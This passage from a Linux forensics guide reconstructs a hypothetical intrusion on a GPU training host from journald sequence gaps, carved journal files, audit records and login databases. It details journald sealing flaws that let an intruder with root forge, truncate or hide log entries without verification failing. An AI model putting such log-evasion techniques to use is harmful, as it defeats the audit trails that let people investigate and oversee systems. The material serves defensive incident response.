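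With JSON output, journalctl replaces any field longer than 4,096 bytes with an empty value unless the investigator adds `--all`, according to the manual page *journalctl(1)*. This can hide evidence, and very long command lines are among the fields most likely to be affected.

### Reading file names and counting missing entries

When journald archives a file, it gives it a name with three parts after the @ sign: a random ID for the series of sequence numbers, the first sequence number in the file and the time of the first entry. The last two are in hexadecimal. For example, a name may end in:

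`0000000000000001-0005d6deeda8543d.journal`

The first number is 1, so this file starts the series. The second is 1,643,627,841,868,861 in decimal. journald counts time in microseconds from the start of 1970, so this is 11:17:21 UTC on 31 January 2022. An investigator who has only a list of file names, perhaps from a backup or from UAC's output, can use this to work out when each file began and how many numbers lie between one file and the next.

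On g17, the last system journal file before the gap ends at sequence number 48,210 and the next begins at 51,377, so 3,166 numbers are missing (51,377 − 48,210 − 1).

These entries may be in another file. By default journald gives each ordinary user a separate file, and it numbers the entries in the system file and all the user files from one counter. If a process running as svc-train logged a message at 02:11, that message may have been numbered 49,000 and written to user-1042.journal, which the intruder did not delete. The system file would then skip from 48,999 to 49,001 even if nobody had tampered with it.

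The user file may also help to date the login. When an account logs in on Ubuntu, systemd normally starts a service manager for it, which logs a burst of start-up messages under the account's user number. A burst at 02:10 in user-1042.journal would support the time of the login without the deleted file. The burst will not appear if the account already had a session open. sshd's message about the login, with the source address and the key's fingerprint, went into the system file because sshd runs as root.

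To count the missing entries, the investigators gather every journal file from the host, including archived user files and files ending in `.journal~`, which journald sets aside after a crash or when it finds damage. They should also search for journal files under unusual names, because journalctl ignores files that don't end in `.journal` or `.journal~`. They export all entries with journalctl from systemd 254 or later, which prints each entry's sequence number and the ID of its series. Numbers from different series can't be compared, so they sort the numbers within each series and list the ones that don't appear in any file. If the user files contained 46 of the 3,166 numbers, 3,120 would still be unaccounted for.

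Entries in user files leave many small gaps in the system file's sequence numbers, whereas a missing system file leaves one long gap between two others. The 3,166 missing entries span 57 minutes, or about 56 per minute, a rate the investigators can compare with that in the neighbouring files. Routine clean-up is an unlikely explanation because journald deletes the oldest files first and would not normally remove one from the middle. Rate limiting doesn't explain the gap either, since journald drops excess messages before numbering them.

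A gap like this in the sequence numbers is good evidence that entries existed and are now missing, but it doesn't show what they contained or who removed them. An unbroken sequence is weaker evidence that nothing is missing. Without sealing, the sequence numbers are ordinary data, and an intruder with root and suitable software could write a false file that fills the gap.

### Carving deleted journal files

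The missing file's contents may still be in free disk space. If ext4's records still list the file's blocks, using those records to recover it is better than carving. Otherwise, the investigators have to carve the file from the free space.

Every journal file begins with the eight letters LPKSHHRH. File systems start files at the beginning of a block, usually 4,096 bytes long, so a carving tool needs to check only the first bytes of each block. The rest of the header contains the machine ID, which shows whether the file came from this host, and the first and last sequence numbers. It also contains the lengths of the header and of the area with the objects, which add up to the used length of the file. If the file occupied consecutive blocks, copying that many bytes produces a file that journalctl can open. Long consecutive runs are likely because journald usually enlarges its files by 8 MB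 at a time.

If new data has overwritten the header, the tool can look for individual objects instead. Debian's *JOURNAL_FILE_FORMAT.md* specifies that every object starts at a multiple of eight bytes and that numbers are little-endian, with the least significant byte first. An entry object begins with the type number 3, has six empty bytes and a plausible size, and then contains its sequence number and wall-clock time. Any one of these conditions would match a lot of unrelated data, but in the g17 case the sequence number must also be between 48,211 and 51,376. From 01:55:38 to 03:07:13 UTC on 3 March 2026, the upper half of every journal timestamp is 00064c15 in hexadecimal, which appears on disk as the bytes 15 4c 06 00. Data that meets all of these conditions is very unlikely to do so by chance.

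A carved entry object contains a sequence number, two timestamps, and links to data objects elsewhere in the file, which hold the message and other fields. The message text is often close by, because journald appends an entry's new data objects just before the entry itself. Entries also share data objects when they have values in common. journald may have written `_UID=0` only once, near the start of the file, and if another program has since overwritten that block, thousands of recovered entries lose their user ID.

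The links are byte offsets from the start of the file, so investigators also need to know where the file started to follow them. A data object contains the offset of the first entry that used it. If investigators can match that entry to one they have carved, they can find the start of the file by subtracting the entry's offset from its position on the disk. This works only if the file's blocks from the start to that entry were consecutive on the disk.

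Entries with the same field value share one data object, which contains a count of the entries that used it. A surviving data object for `_AUDIT_LOGINUID=1042` would therefore show how many entries in that file came from svc-train's sessions, even if none of those entries survived.

By default, journald compresses any field longer than 512 bytes, which hides its text from a plain search. Most login messages are shorter, so a search for "Accepted publickey for svc-train" can find them in raw disk blocks. Long command lines and error reports are usually compressed. To read them, a tool has to find the data object, check its flags to identify which of three compression methods journald used, and decompress the contents. Partial damage to a compressed field may make all of it unreadable.

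An investigator can also check a reassembled entry by hashing each recovered field, combining the hashes, and comparing the result with the combined hash stored in the entry object. This works even if the file's header is gone. In newer files the hashes of individual data objects depend on an ID in the header, but systemd calculates the combined hash without it. A match makes it very likely that the right fields are together, but it doesn't show that the entry is genuine, because the calculation involves no secret.

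### What journalctl --verify checks

The command `journalctl --verify` tests each journal file separately. If a file has no seals, the command checks only that the file is internally consistent, such as whether links lead to objects of the right type and whether the stored hashes match the data.

A journal file can fail verification without having been tampered with. Red Hat's *Veryfying systemd journal files with "journalctl --verify" reports corrupted journals* describes an ordinary support case in which the system file passes but one user's file fails with "missing entry array" and "Bad message". Sudden power loss can leave a file half updated, and so can copying it while journald is writing. journald syncs ordinary messages to disk only every five minutes, so the newest file on g17 may well fail after the investigators cut the power. They can compare it with the copy they made while the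 host was running.

A journal that passes the test may still have been tampered with. A forged file passes if it is written correctly, and the test can't detect missing files. On g17, every remaining journal file could pass even though 3,166 entries are missing.

### How sealing works

Sealing helps detect forged journal files that would otherwise pass verification. It lets an investigator check whether anyone has altered entries from before a break-in, even if the intruder later gained root. The setting is on by default but has no effect until an administrator creates keys with `journalctl --setup-keys`, so many hosts have no seals. Sealing covers only journals on disk, and creating the keys after an intrusion does not protect earlier entries.

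The command produces a sealing key, which stays on the host in the journal's directory, and a verification key, which the administrator stores somewhere else. Sealing divides time into periods of 15 minutes by default, each with its own secret.

At the end of each period, journald uses that period's secret to calculate a tag from the objects it has written since the previous tag. The tag is an HMAC, a kind of checksum that only someone with the secret can produce. journald appends the tag to the file and derives the next period's secret from the current one, which it then erases.

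The derivation works in one direction only. journald squares the secret and keeps the remainder after dividing by a very large number N:

x₁ = x₀² mod N, x₂ = x₁² mod N, and so on.

N is the product of two large primes that the host does not store. Squaring a secret modulo N to get the next one is easy, but recovering the previous one requires finding a square root modulo N, which is as hard as factoring N. An intruder who reads the current secret can therefore calculate all the later ones but none of the earlier ones.

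The verifier needs the secrets for old periods and can recreate them from the verification key, which includes the starting value and the information needed to recover the primes. Someone who knows the primes can calculate the value for any period directly, because xᵢ is x₀ raised to the power 2ⁱ, and the primes allow a shortcut for such large powers. A year has 35,040 periods of 15 minutes, so without the shortcut a verifier might have to do tens of thousands of squarings in sequence.

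The verification key is therefore a secret too. Anyone who has it can produce valid tags for any period, past or future. If an administrator keeps it on a shared cluster directory that g17 mounts, the seals provide very little evidence that the journal is intact.

The tag covers the type, size and contents of each object, and the links from entries to their fields. It leaves out the indexes and lists, because journald has to update those as it adds entries. The verifier checks the indexes and lists separately, which proved to be a weak point.

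The 15-minute period is a serious limitation on g17. Suppose someone had set up sealing, with periods starting on the quarter hour. svc-train logged in at 02:10 and became root at 02:12, when the secret for 02:00 to 02:15 would still have been on the host. The intruder could have altered the login record, the most important entry, before journald sealed it. Entries from before 02:00 would still be protected. With one-minute periods, journald would have sealed the login before the session became root. Shorter periods use more processor time, which a GPU host can probably spare.

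### Three flaws in sealing

The method above is sound in theory, but systemd's implementation had three flaws from its introduction in 2012. Dörre and Ottenhues described them in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald* and built software to demonstrate the attacks. Each flaw let an intruder change what an investigator sees without `journalctl --verify` reporting a problem.

The most serious flaw allowed an intruder to forge old entries, which sealing is meant to prevent. The verifier checked that no entry was newer than the period of its seal, but it did not check whether an entry was older. An intruder with root could therefore change entries from last week and seal them with today's secret. The fix makes the verifier reject entries that are too old for their seal.

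Another flaw let an intruder cut entries off the end of the log, usually the most important part after a break-in, without being detected. If no messages arrived during a period, journald moved on to the next secret without writing a tag, so a log with its last periods removed looked the same as a log from a quiet host. The fix makes journald account for every period, including empty ones, so that missing periods can be detected.

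The remaining flaw allowed an intruder to hide entries from filtered views. When an investigator filters the journal for one service, journalctl uses lists that the tags do not cover. The verifier did not fully check these lists, so a file manipulated this way could still pass verification.

systemd's maintainers reportedly denied that any of these was a security vulnerability, and the public vulnerability records still list them as disputed. They did merge the fixes for forgery and truncation, which appeared in systemd 255 in December 2023. The truncation fix is weaker than the one that Dörre and Ottenhues proposed. journald still writes a seal whenever it stops, for example during a restart, without changing the secret. If that happened in the last full period before the break-in, an intruder could still remove the messages that followed the restart in that period.

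Dörre and Ottenhues also prove that a corrected version of the method is secure. In their model, the attacker can send any messages to the log, see the result, and then break in and take the current secret. The attacker wins by producing a log that passes verification but differs from the original in some period before the break-in. Such a log must be shorter than the original, longer, or different in some sealed block. A shorter log would lack the final seal of some period and fail verification. A longer or altered log would need a valid tag that the host never made, so the attacker would have to forge an HMAC tag without the secret, which cryptographers consider infeasible.

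This is strong evidence for the basic design, but it doesn't cover everything in systemd. The model treats a log as a single list, so it leaves out the lookup lists behind the filtering flaw and logs that span several files. It also describes the stricter truncation fix, not the one systemd merged. It assumes that the host erases old secrets, which is hard to guarantee. A solid-state drive may keep an old copy of a block after the system overwrites it, and a disk snapshot or an old backup could contain the secrets too.

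The filtering flaw appears to remain open. Dörre and Ottenhues published a patch but do not report that systemd merged it, and Debian's *CVE-2023-31437* lists even version 262 as vulnerable. A simple precaution is to export the complete log without filters, then search the exported text with another program.

### Which distributions have the fixes

Version numbers are the best guide to whether a system has these flaws, because the distributions' security pages are misleading. Debian's *CVE-2023-31439* still lists versions 257 and 262 as vulnerable to forgery, although both came out after the fix. Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-31437* (2023) lists several releases as "not affected" by the filtering flaw, but only because systemd's developers dispute it. SUSE does not intend to fix the forgery flaw in any of the products it lists, according to cvelogic's *CVE-2023-31439*.

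| Distribution | systemd version | Forgery and truncation fixes, judging by version |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 12 | 252 | No |
| Debian 13 | 257 | Yes |
| Ubuntu 22.04 | 249 | No |
| Ubuntu 24.04 (g17) | 255 | Yes |
| Ubuntu 26.04 | 259 | Yes |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 | 252 | No |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 | 257 | Yes |
| SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 15 | 254 or earlier | No |

Distributors sometimes add a fix to an older release without changing its main version number, so a "No" is worth checking against the package's change history.

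The fix for the forgery flaw is a check in the verifier, so the systemd version on the investigator's machine matters more than the version on the host. An investigator can copy sealed files from a Debian 12 host and verify them with systemd 255 or later to detect this kind of forgery. The check should not cause false alarms, because older versions of journald never sealed old entries with a newer secret in normal operation. The truncation fix also changed what journald writes, so it protects only files from hosts that were already running version 255 or later.

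### What a valid seal leaves open

When verification succeeds, journalctl reports the time span that the seals cover. Entries after that span have no protection. Neither do entries from the period in which the intruder gained root, or later, because the intruder would have had the current secret and could have sealed false entries as they were written. On g17, that would include everything from 02:12 to the investigators' arrival at 09:30.

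Seals also do not reliably reveal a missing file. Verification checks each file separately, so two sealed files can both be valid even if one ends at 01:50 and the next begins at 02:47. Dörre and Ottenhues leave the question of completeness across several files to further work. Investigators have to look for gaps by comparing the time spans and sequence numbers of neighbouring files.

Missing or faulty seals can have innocent causes. In Debian's *Bug#1091636*, an administrator reports that journald regularly failed to write the closing tag when it archived a file. This happened on all of their Debian machines, almost daily on some, though verification still mostly passed. journald logs an error when it fails to write the tag, so investigators who find a file without its last tag should look for that error around the same time before they suspect an intruder.

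Even a perfect seal protects only what journald stored. If a program sent a false message at 01:30, journald sealed it, and verification will confirm that nobody has changed it since.

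## Using audit records after audit.log has been emptied

The intruder truncated g17's audit.log at 02:47, so at 09:30 the file contains only what auditd has appended since the truncation. Copies of the earlier records may remain in several other places. The kernel numbers audit events in sequence, so an investigator can also use the later records to estimate how many events are missing.

### From a system call to a line in audit.log

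An administrator loads audit rules into the kernel with auditctl. A typical rule names some system calls, adds conditions such as a user or a directory, and attaches a key, a label for finding the results later. When a program makes a system call, the kernel compares it with the rules as the call ends, and the first rule that matches decides whether the kernel records it.

One event usually produces several records, each a line of text with its own type. They all carry the same stamp, such as `audit(1772504040.318:20417)`. The part before the colon is the time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 02:14:00 UTC on 3 March 2026, and the part after it is the serial number. Serial numbers come from a single counter that restarts at every boot, according to Faith's *audit.c*, the kernel source file for the audit subsystem.

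When sshd or PAM sends an audit message about a login, the kernel adds the sender's process ID, user ID and login UID, so the sender can't set those values.

The kernel queues finished audit records in memory. A kernel thread removes each record, broadcasts a copy to any listening program, such as journald, and sends the record to auditd. auditd appends it to audit.log and can pass a copy to plug-ins. If the queue exceeds its limit, the kernel normally pauses the program that caused the event, for up to 60 seconds by default, before it drops the record. A busy host may therefore slow down a lot before it loses any records.

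Records from different events can be interleaved or out of order in the file, according to Ubuntu's manual page for auditd.conf. Investigators have to group the records by timestamp and serial number, which the search program ausearch does automatically.

### Reading one command-execution event

Programs start other programs with the system call execve. If g17 had a rule for execve, and the root session used Docker to start its container at 02:14, the event might look like this, with some fields left out:

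```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1772504040.318:20417): arch=c000003e syscall=59 success=yes exit=0 ppid=31877 pid=31902 auid=1042 uid=0 euid=0 tty=pts1 ses=214 comm="docker" exe="/usr/bin/docker" key="exec"
type=EXECVE msg=audit(1772504040.318:20417): argc=6 a0="docker" a1="run" a2="-d" a3="-v" a4="/data/ckpt:/ckpt" a5="train:v3"
type=CWD msg=audit(1772504040.318:20417): cwd="/root"
type=PATH msg=audit(1772504040.318:20417): item=0 name="/usr/bin/docker" inode=1835264 dev=08:02 ouid=0 nametype=NORMAL
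type=PROCTITLE msg=audit(1772504040.318:20417): proctitle=646F636B65720072756E...
```

The SYSCALL record describes the call and the process that made it. The value c000003e stands for the x86-64 architecture, on which system call 59 is execve. The call succeeded, and process 31902, a child of 31877, began running `/usr/bin/docker`. It ran as root (uid=0) in a session that svc-train had opened (auid=1042).

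The EXECVE record contains the command's arguments, which in this example show that the container had the host's directory /data/ckpt mounted as /ckpt. CWD gives the working directory, and PATH gives the name, inode and device of the program file. PROCTITLE repeats the command line in hexadecimal, because zero bytes separate the arguments.

The kernel writes other strings in hexadecimal if they contain a space, a double quote or an unusual character. A file called "my file" appears as 6D792066696C65, so a plain text search for its name finds nothing. The command `ausearch --input /evidence/audit --loginuid 1042 -i` decodes these values and lists every event in the copied logs from svc-train's sessions.

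### Following root back to the account that logged in

Before anyone logs in, a process normally has the login UID 4294967295, meaning "unset". When PAM sets the login UID at login, the kernel also assigns a new session number. Every process started in the session inherits both, so svc-train's root session on g17 still had the login UID 1042.

An automated account on a training cluster, such as svc-train, may have several sessions open at once, all with the same login UID, so investigators use the session number to tell them apart. If the record of the container command has ses=214, they look for the LOGIN record with ses=214. The records that sshd and PAM wrote for that session usually include the source address, which would identify the other cluster host.

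The login UID identifies an account, so it can't show who was using svc-train's key. Root normally has the privilege to change it, although the kernel then writes another LOGIN record with the old and new values. An administrator can prevent changes with the option `--loginuid-immutable`, but this causes problems in some containers, according to Ubuntu's manual page for auditctl.

A more common problem on training hosts is that processes inside a container often don't inherit the user's login UID. The `docker` command sends a request to a background service, which starts the container. That service started at boot, so its login UID is unset, and every process in the container inherits that unset value. On g17, the command at 02:14 could have auid=1042 while a program reading checkpoints inside the container had auid=4294967295. Investigators would have to connect the two through the container's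 start time and process IDs.

### Where copies of the records may remain

| Copy | When it exists | What to expect on g17 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated files such as audit.log.1 | auditd's settings tell it to rotate | Probably intact if present, since the intruder truncated only audit.log |
| Systemd journal | journald's audit socket was active | The copies from 01:50 to 02:47 went with the deleted journal file; others may remain |
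| Text logs | journald or a plug-in passed the records to rsyslog | Deleted, but perhaps still open in rsyslog |
| Kernel message buffer | auditd was not connected, or a queue overflowed | Mostly records from early in the boot |
| Another machine | Someone set up forwarding | The best copy, if it exists |
| Plug-in's disk queue | The forwarding plug-in saves unsent records | Useful if the network was down |
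| Kernel hold queue | auditd was disconnected and the host booted with audit=1 | Empty if auditd kept running |

auditd rotates by size, not by date. The settings file that comes with it on Ubuntu normally keeps five files of 8 MiB each, while a file without the num_logs setting keeps no old logs at all. On a quiet host, audit.log.1 may end days before the intrusion. On a busy one, audit.log may have reached 8 MiB between 02:10 and 02:47, and the record of the login would then be in audit.log.1.

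journald receives audit records through a separate socket, which systemd starts only if the kernel supports auditing and journald has permission to read the records. The distribution can also leave the socket out. CentOS removed it in one package patch, and CentOS added it back in another change, so investigators should check the disk image instead of relying on the distribution's name. journald's Audit setting is a different matter, as it controls whether journald turns kernel auditing on. The *gentoo journald audit r3.patch* changes the default from "yes" to "keep", which leaves auditing as it was. With "keep", journald still collects records if another program has turned auditing on.

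If the socket is active, two more copies of the audit records may exist. Steve Grubb (2019), who wrote the audit tools, explained on the audit mailing list that journald stores one copy and relays another to rsyslog. On g17, the second copy might still be in a deleted syslog file that rsyslog has open. The systemd journal's _AUDIT_ID field contains the serial number, so investigators can match these copies to the gap in audit.log.

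While auditd is connected, the kernel normally doesn't print audit records to its message buffer. If auditd disconnects, the kernel prints them there, but it limits the rate, so some records from busy periods will be missing. The kernel also keeps the records in a hold queue if the host booted with the option `audit=1`. When this queue is full, the kernel drops new records and keeps the oldest ones, which are likely to be the most useful if an intruder has just stopped auditd. Restarting auditd would write the queued records to audit.log, but it could also overwrite freed disk blocks. It is safer to capture the memory first and search the image for Unix timestamps from the relevant period. On g17, the period from 02:10 to 02:47 corresponds to timestamps 1772503800 to 1772506020.

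The memory image may contain other remnants, including text from audit.log that Linux had cached before the truncation. The freed blocks on disk may also still hold the old text, which investigators can try to recover with ext4 tools.

Investigators can find auditd's plug-ins in /etc/audit/plugins.d. One sends records to syslog and another sends them to a remote server. The remote plug-in can save unsent records in a file, usually under /var/spool/audit. Some sites use a different program instead of auditd. Slack's *syscall auditing at scale*, an older post, describes go-audit, the replacement Slack wrote, and Slack's preference for sending everything to another machine immediately. Records on a central server may be hard to match to a host because auditd doesn't add a host name unless an administrator sets name_format.

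### Telling removal from overload, a reboot and filtering

Suppose the last event in g17's audit.log.1 is number 18,902, from 23:31 on 2 March, and the first in the emptied audit.log is number 20,771, from 02:49. Then 1,868 events are missing (20,771 − 18,902 − 1), or about nine per minute over 198 minutes. Investigators can compare that rate with the rate in the older files. They should leave out records whose type begins with DAEMON_, because auditd writes those itself and numbers them separately.

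To find out why the events are missing, investigators also need the kernel's counter of lost records. `auditctl -s` prints it on the running host, together with auditd's process ID, which is 0 if auditd isn't connected. They should save this output before cutting the power, since the counter returns to zero at boot.

The counter doesn't include every loss, and some losses leave no gap in the serial numbers. In Faith's code, the kernel numbers a record before dropping it for exceeding a rate limit, which leaves a gap, but drops a record without numbering it when the queue is full.

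| Cause | Serial numbers | Lost counter | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone emptied or deleted the log | One long gap | Unchanged | auditd shows no interruption |
| Queue full | Often no gap, though some events may lack records | Rises | Kernel message "backlog limit exceeded" |
| Rate limit exceeded | Scattered gaps | Rises | Kernel message "rate limit exceeded" |
| auditd stopped, host booted without audit=1 | Gap | Unchanged | Stop and start records; some events in the kernel log |
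| auditd stopped, host booted with audit=1 | No gap until the hold queue overflows | Rises after the overflow | Stop and start records |
| auditd stopped writing because the disk was full | Gap | Unchanged | Warnings in the system log, depending on the settings |
| Reboot | Start again from 1 | Back to zero | A record with "state=initialized"; a new boot ID in the systemd journal |
| A rule excluded the events | No gap | Unchanged | A rule-change record, if someone added the rule after boot |

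On g17, a long gap, a lost counter of zero and an auditd process that has run since before the intrusion would together be strong evidence that records were removed. A few isolated gaps would be much weaker evidence, and investigators should check whether older files have similar gaps.

Start and stop records can show who interrupted auditd. When a process signals auditd to stop, the kernel records the process's ID and login UID, and auditd can include them in its final DAEMON_END record. If someone kills auditd outright, it can't write this record. When auditd starts again, the kernel logs a CONFIG_CHANGE record with its new process ID. A start without an earlier stop therefore suggests a crash, a forced kill or a missing record.

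Changes to the rules also produce CONFIG_CHANGE records, which normally include the login UID and session number of whoever made the change. Resetting the lost counter produces one as well, with the counter's old value. The intruder removed any such records from before 02:47, but investigators can still compare the rules in the kernel, which `auditctl -l` lists, with the rule files on disk. If a rule is in the files but not in the kernel, someone may have removed it after boot, or it may have failed to load.

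### What the default rules record

On Ubuntu, auditd normally starts without any rules for system calls. The log still contains messages from sshd, PAM and systemd about logins, sessions and services, as well as records that the kernel writes without a rule, such as actions blocked by AppArmor, Ubuntu's access-control system. On g17, these would probably have included the login at 02:10 and the root session at 02:12, but not most of the commands or any ordinary reads of checkpoint files.

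The container may have left an indirect trace even without an audit rule. If Docker connected it to the default network bridge, the kernel would have logged an ANOM_PROMISCUOUS record when the container's interface joined the bridge and another when it left. Two such records at 02:14 and 02:41 would support those times. But many training containers use the host's network directly and leave no such records.

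Some systems install the rule `never,task`, which makes every new process skip the rules for system calls. An administrator who adds other rules without removing this one may believe that the host records program starts when it doesn't. Investigators can treat the absence of an event as evidence only if they know that a working rule would have recorded it.

### Rules for checkpoint access and what they cost

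These rules would record opened checkpoints, program starts and changes to the audit logs:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/data/ckpt -F perm=r -k ckpt-read
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve,execveat -k exec
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/var/log/audit -F perm=wa -k audit-log
-e 2
```

The first rule covers the directory and everything below it. It records when a program opens a file for reading, but not each later read, because recording every read would overwhelm the log. Investigators can therefore see that a process opened a checkpoint, but not how much of it the process read or whether the data left the host.

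Common templates limit such rules to processes with a login UID. That would be a mistake here, because most processes in Docker containers don't have one. Without that condition, the rule should also match access from inside a container. The PATH record may then show the file's path inside the container, such as /ckpt/model-0001, but the inode and device numbers help link that path to the file on the host.

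If an administrator loads the rule before mounting the shared checkpoint storage, the rule may also not cover the mounted files until someone runs `auditctl -q` or reloads the rule. io_uring, a newer Linux interface for file operations, needs rules in a separate list. The complete set should also include `arch=b32` versions of the rules for 32-bit programs.

The third rule can leave a record of the truncation in the emptied audit.log. The kernel logs a system call as it ends, so the file is already empty when auditd receives the record and appends it. With this rule on g17, one of the first lines in the new audit.log could have identified the program and the login UID that emptied it.

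The last line, `-e 2`, locks the configuration until the next reboot. The kernel rejects and records any attempt to change the rules, so investigators have more reason to believe that the rules they find at 09:30 were also in force at 02:14. The lock doesn't protect audit.log or stop root from killing auditd.

An event for one opened file takes roughly 1 KB. If eight training processes each open 1,000 checkpoint files, they produce 8,000 events. These take about 8 MB, which nearly fills one log file of the usual size. Five such loads would push almost all older records out of the rotated files. If the same directory also contained training data, and jobs opened 10 million small files a day, the log would grow by about 10 GB a day. A checkpoint rule should cover the narrowest possible directory, and the administrator should raise the storage limits or forward the records before enabling it.

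Legitimate jobs routinely open checkpoints, so most of these events will be harmless. Investigators have to look for an unusual combination of account, program and time.

### How much auditing slows a host

Recording every read and write would let investigators answer more questions, but it can slow a server severely. *eAudit*, a 2024 study by Sekar, Kimm and Aich, tested auditd logging 80 system calls, including all reads and writes, on a two-core machine with 8 GB of memory. The test used two single-threaded workloads, one that imitated a mail server and one that repeatedly started a tiny program. auditd lost no events, but it slowed the mail workload about eightfold and the other about fivefold. On the mail workload, the research systems CamFlow and PROVBPF lost about 66% and 98%, respectively, of the events that the study counted.

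The mail workload produced 26 GB of auditd records in three minutes, or about 144 MB per second. At that rate, the usual five 8 MiB log files would hold less than a third of a second of records.

Sekar and colleagues then built eAudit, which collects events through eBPF and stores them in a compact format. In the same tests, its overhead was 4.5%, and its log files were about a tenth the size of other tools' logs.

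In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar later tested auditd on a faster, 12-core machine. Its average overhead across three server workloads was about 40% with one core in use and about 350% with eight. The trend is worrying for GPU hosts, which often have far more cores, but neither study tested model training. Both also recorded far more system calls than the rules above would, so a narrow checkpoint rule should add much less overhead.

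### Research on tamper-evident auditing

Forwarding protects a record only once it has left the host. In *Logging to the Danger Zone*, Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020) drew attention to the interval between an event and the protection of its record. During that interval, an intruder who gains root can still remove or change the record. Sekar and colleagues stopped their workloads and counted the records that auditd had yet to write, finding averages of 79,067 and 87,963. Mishra and Sekar found delays of roughly 1 to 10 seconds under heavy load.

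These delays would hardly have mattered on g17. The intruder emptied audit.log 35 minutes after gaining root, long after auditd had written the login records, so immediate forwarding would have saved them.

Paccagnella and colleagues responded to the problem with KennyLoggings, which adds a cryptographic tag to each record inside the kernel. QuickLog2 later made the method faster. Both are still difficult to use because, as Mishra and Sekar report, each works with only one old kernel version and adds about 3,000% overhead to workloads at eight cores, far more than auditd does.

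*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib et al., 2025) presents Nitro, which works through eBPF and needs no changes to the kernel. The host starts with a secret shared with an auditor, who later checks the log on another machine. For each record, Nitro calculates a tag from the record, the current key and the previous tag, then immediately replaces the key. journald's sealing follows the same principle but changes its key only every 15 minutes, whereas Nitro would have protected the record of g17's 02:10 login almost at once.

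Each processor core has its own key and tag, so the cores don't have to wait for one another. Nitro also saves an encrypted copy of the tag from time to time, which helps the auditor find where an alteration begins.

Zhao and colleagues tested Nitro on virtual machines with 36 logical cores and 300 GB of memory. They ran seven demanding workloads with 16 threads and repeated each experiment 30 times. The share of log data that each system lost varied with the workload:

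| System | Log data lost |
|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit with Nitro's tags added | 10% to 52% |
| eAudit without tags | 0% to 5% |
| Nitro | 0% to 2% |

QuickLog2 is built on auditd, and Zhao and colleagues attribute much of QuickLog2's loss to auditd. This is consistent with the finding that auditd lost nothing on a small machine, because the new workloads were much heavier and QuickLog2 adds its own delays. Even Nitro's small losses could matter in an investigation, because if a record disappears after Nitro has included it in the tag, the check will probably fail just as it would after tampering.

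Mishra and Sekar's system, WinSeal, extends eAudit and handles such losses better by deriving each record's key from its sequence number, so investigators can still verify later records after one goes missing. It also sends records over SSH to a server where the host can add entries but not change existing ones. Records typically spent 0.7 to 5 milliseconds on the host before WinSeal sent them. This short delay depends on a fast, reliable network, because records pile up on the host during even a brief interruption. The total overhead was 9.5%, or 15% with tamper detection.

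Tags can show that someone removed records, but they can't restore them. Like journald's seals, they also can't authenticate anything written after an intruder takes control of the host. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents that has the same limit, even though fingerprints of the log are regularly stored on a blockchain.

None of these systems appears to be in ordinary use. The code for Nitro, eAudit and WinSeal is public, but the major distributions still provide auditd as their standard audit service. On a host like g17, investigators will probably find audit records without cryptographic tags.

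## Reconstructing logins from wtmp, btmp, lastlog and their replacements

The intruder on g17 truncated wtmp, the history of logins, but left btmp and lastlog alone. Each login database is a separate file, so lastlog still contains svc-train's login at 02:10.

### What each database records

utmp lists current sessions, and programs reuse its records, so it keeps little history. wtmp has the same format, but programs only append to it, and it also includes restarts and some clock changes. btmp uses the same format for failed logins. In lastlog, each new login overwrites the account's previous record.

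sshd can write to all four files. The login program covers logins at a console, systemd adds restarts, and some terminal programs add entries of their own. sshd normally writes to btmp after a failed password but not after a rejected key, so btmp may be almost empty on a cluster that accepts only keys. It can also contain passwords, because people sometimes type one where the user name belongs.

According to the manual page *utmp(5)*, none of the programs that maintain wtmp will create it if it is missing. If the intruder had deleted wtmp, logins would have left no entries there until something recreated the file, as systemd normally does at the next restart. Truncation left the file in place, so programs kept adding to it after 02:47.

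### Record layouts and the surviving login on g17

A record in utmp, wtmp or btmp is 384 bytes on x86-64 and 400 bytes on 64-bit Arm, because the session ID and time fields are larger on Arm.

| Field | Starts at byte, x86-64 | Starts at byte, 64-bit Arm |
|---|---|---|
| Record type | 0 | 0 |
| Process ID | 4 | 4 |
| Terminal | 8 | 8 |
| Short terminal ID | 40 | 40 |
| User name | 44 | 44 |
| Remote host | 76 | 76 |
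| Exit status | 332 | 332 |
| Session ID | 336 | 336 |
| Time, in seconds since 1970 | 340 | 344 |
| Microseconds | 344 | 352 |
| Remote address | 348 | 360 |
| Unused | 364 | 376 |

A lastlog record on x86-64 takes 292 bytes: 4 for the time, 32 for the terminal and 256 for the remote host. It contains no user name. The record's position identifies the account, since each record starts at the user number times 292. For svc-train, that is 1042 × 292 = byte 304,264. An investigator can print this record from the disk image:

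`dd if=/evidence/var/log/lastlog bs=292 skip=1042 count=1 | xxd`

If the login happened at 02:10:00, the output starts with the bytes f8 42 a6 69, which encode 1,772,503,800 with the least significant byte first. The terminal and the remote host follow. The remote host is especially useful on g17 because the intruder deleted the text log and the journal file that also contained it.

The record has survived because nobody has logged in to a terminal as svc-train since 02:10. Investigators should avoid testing the account on the live host, since a single login would overwrite the record.

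lastlog can also look alarmingly large. If a cluster's central directory assigns user numbers around one billion, the file appears to be about 292 GB long. Most of that is a gap that takes up no disk space, but a careless copy may write out all the zeros.

The Arm layout matters for GPU servers built around NVIDIA's Grace processors. Weimer (2024), in *login*, added a test of the expected record sizes to the GNU C Library, which most Linux programs use. Its defaults are 400 bytes for a wtmp record and 296 for a lastlog record. x86 and 32-bit Arm override these with 384 and 292, but 64-bit Arm uses the defaults. On a 64-bit Arm host, user 1042's lastlog record would therefore start at byte 308,432.

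*utmp Format* (2024), a message to the Linux kernel mailing list, reports the same difference. It is too pessimistic in saying that investigators can't reliably read these files away from the original system, because using the correct record size solves most of the problem. But an x86 program reading a wtmp file from 64-bit Arm looks for the time four bytes too early and normally dates the first record to 1970. Each later record is misaligned by another 16 bytes, and the result can easily look like tampering.

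### Signs of tampering and their innocent causes

The program utmpdump prints one line for each record in utmp, wtmp or btmp. If sshd closed the intruder's session normally at 02:49, the emptied wtmp on g17 could begin like this, with some spaces left out:

`[8] [31804] [] [] [pts/1] [] [0.0.0.0] [2026-03-03T02:49:07,412903+00:00]`

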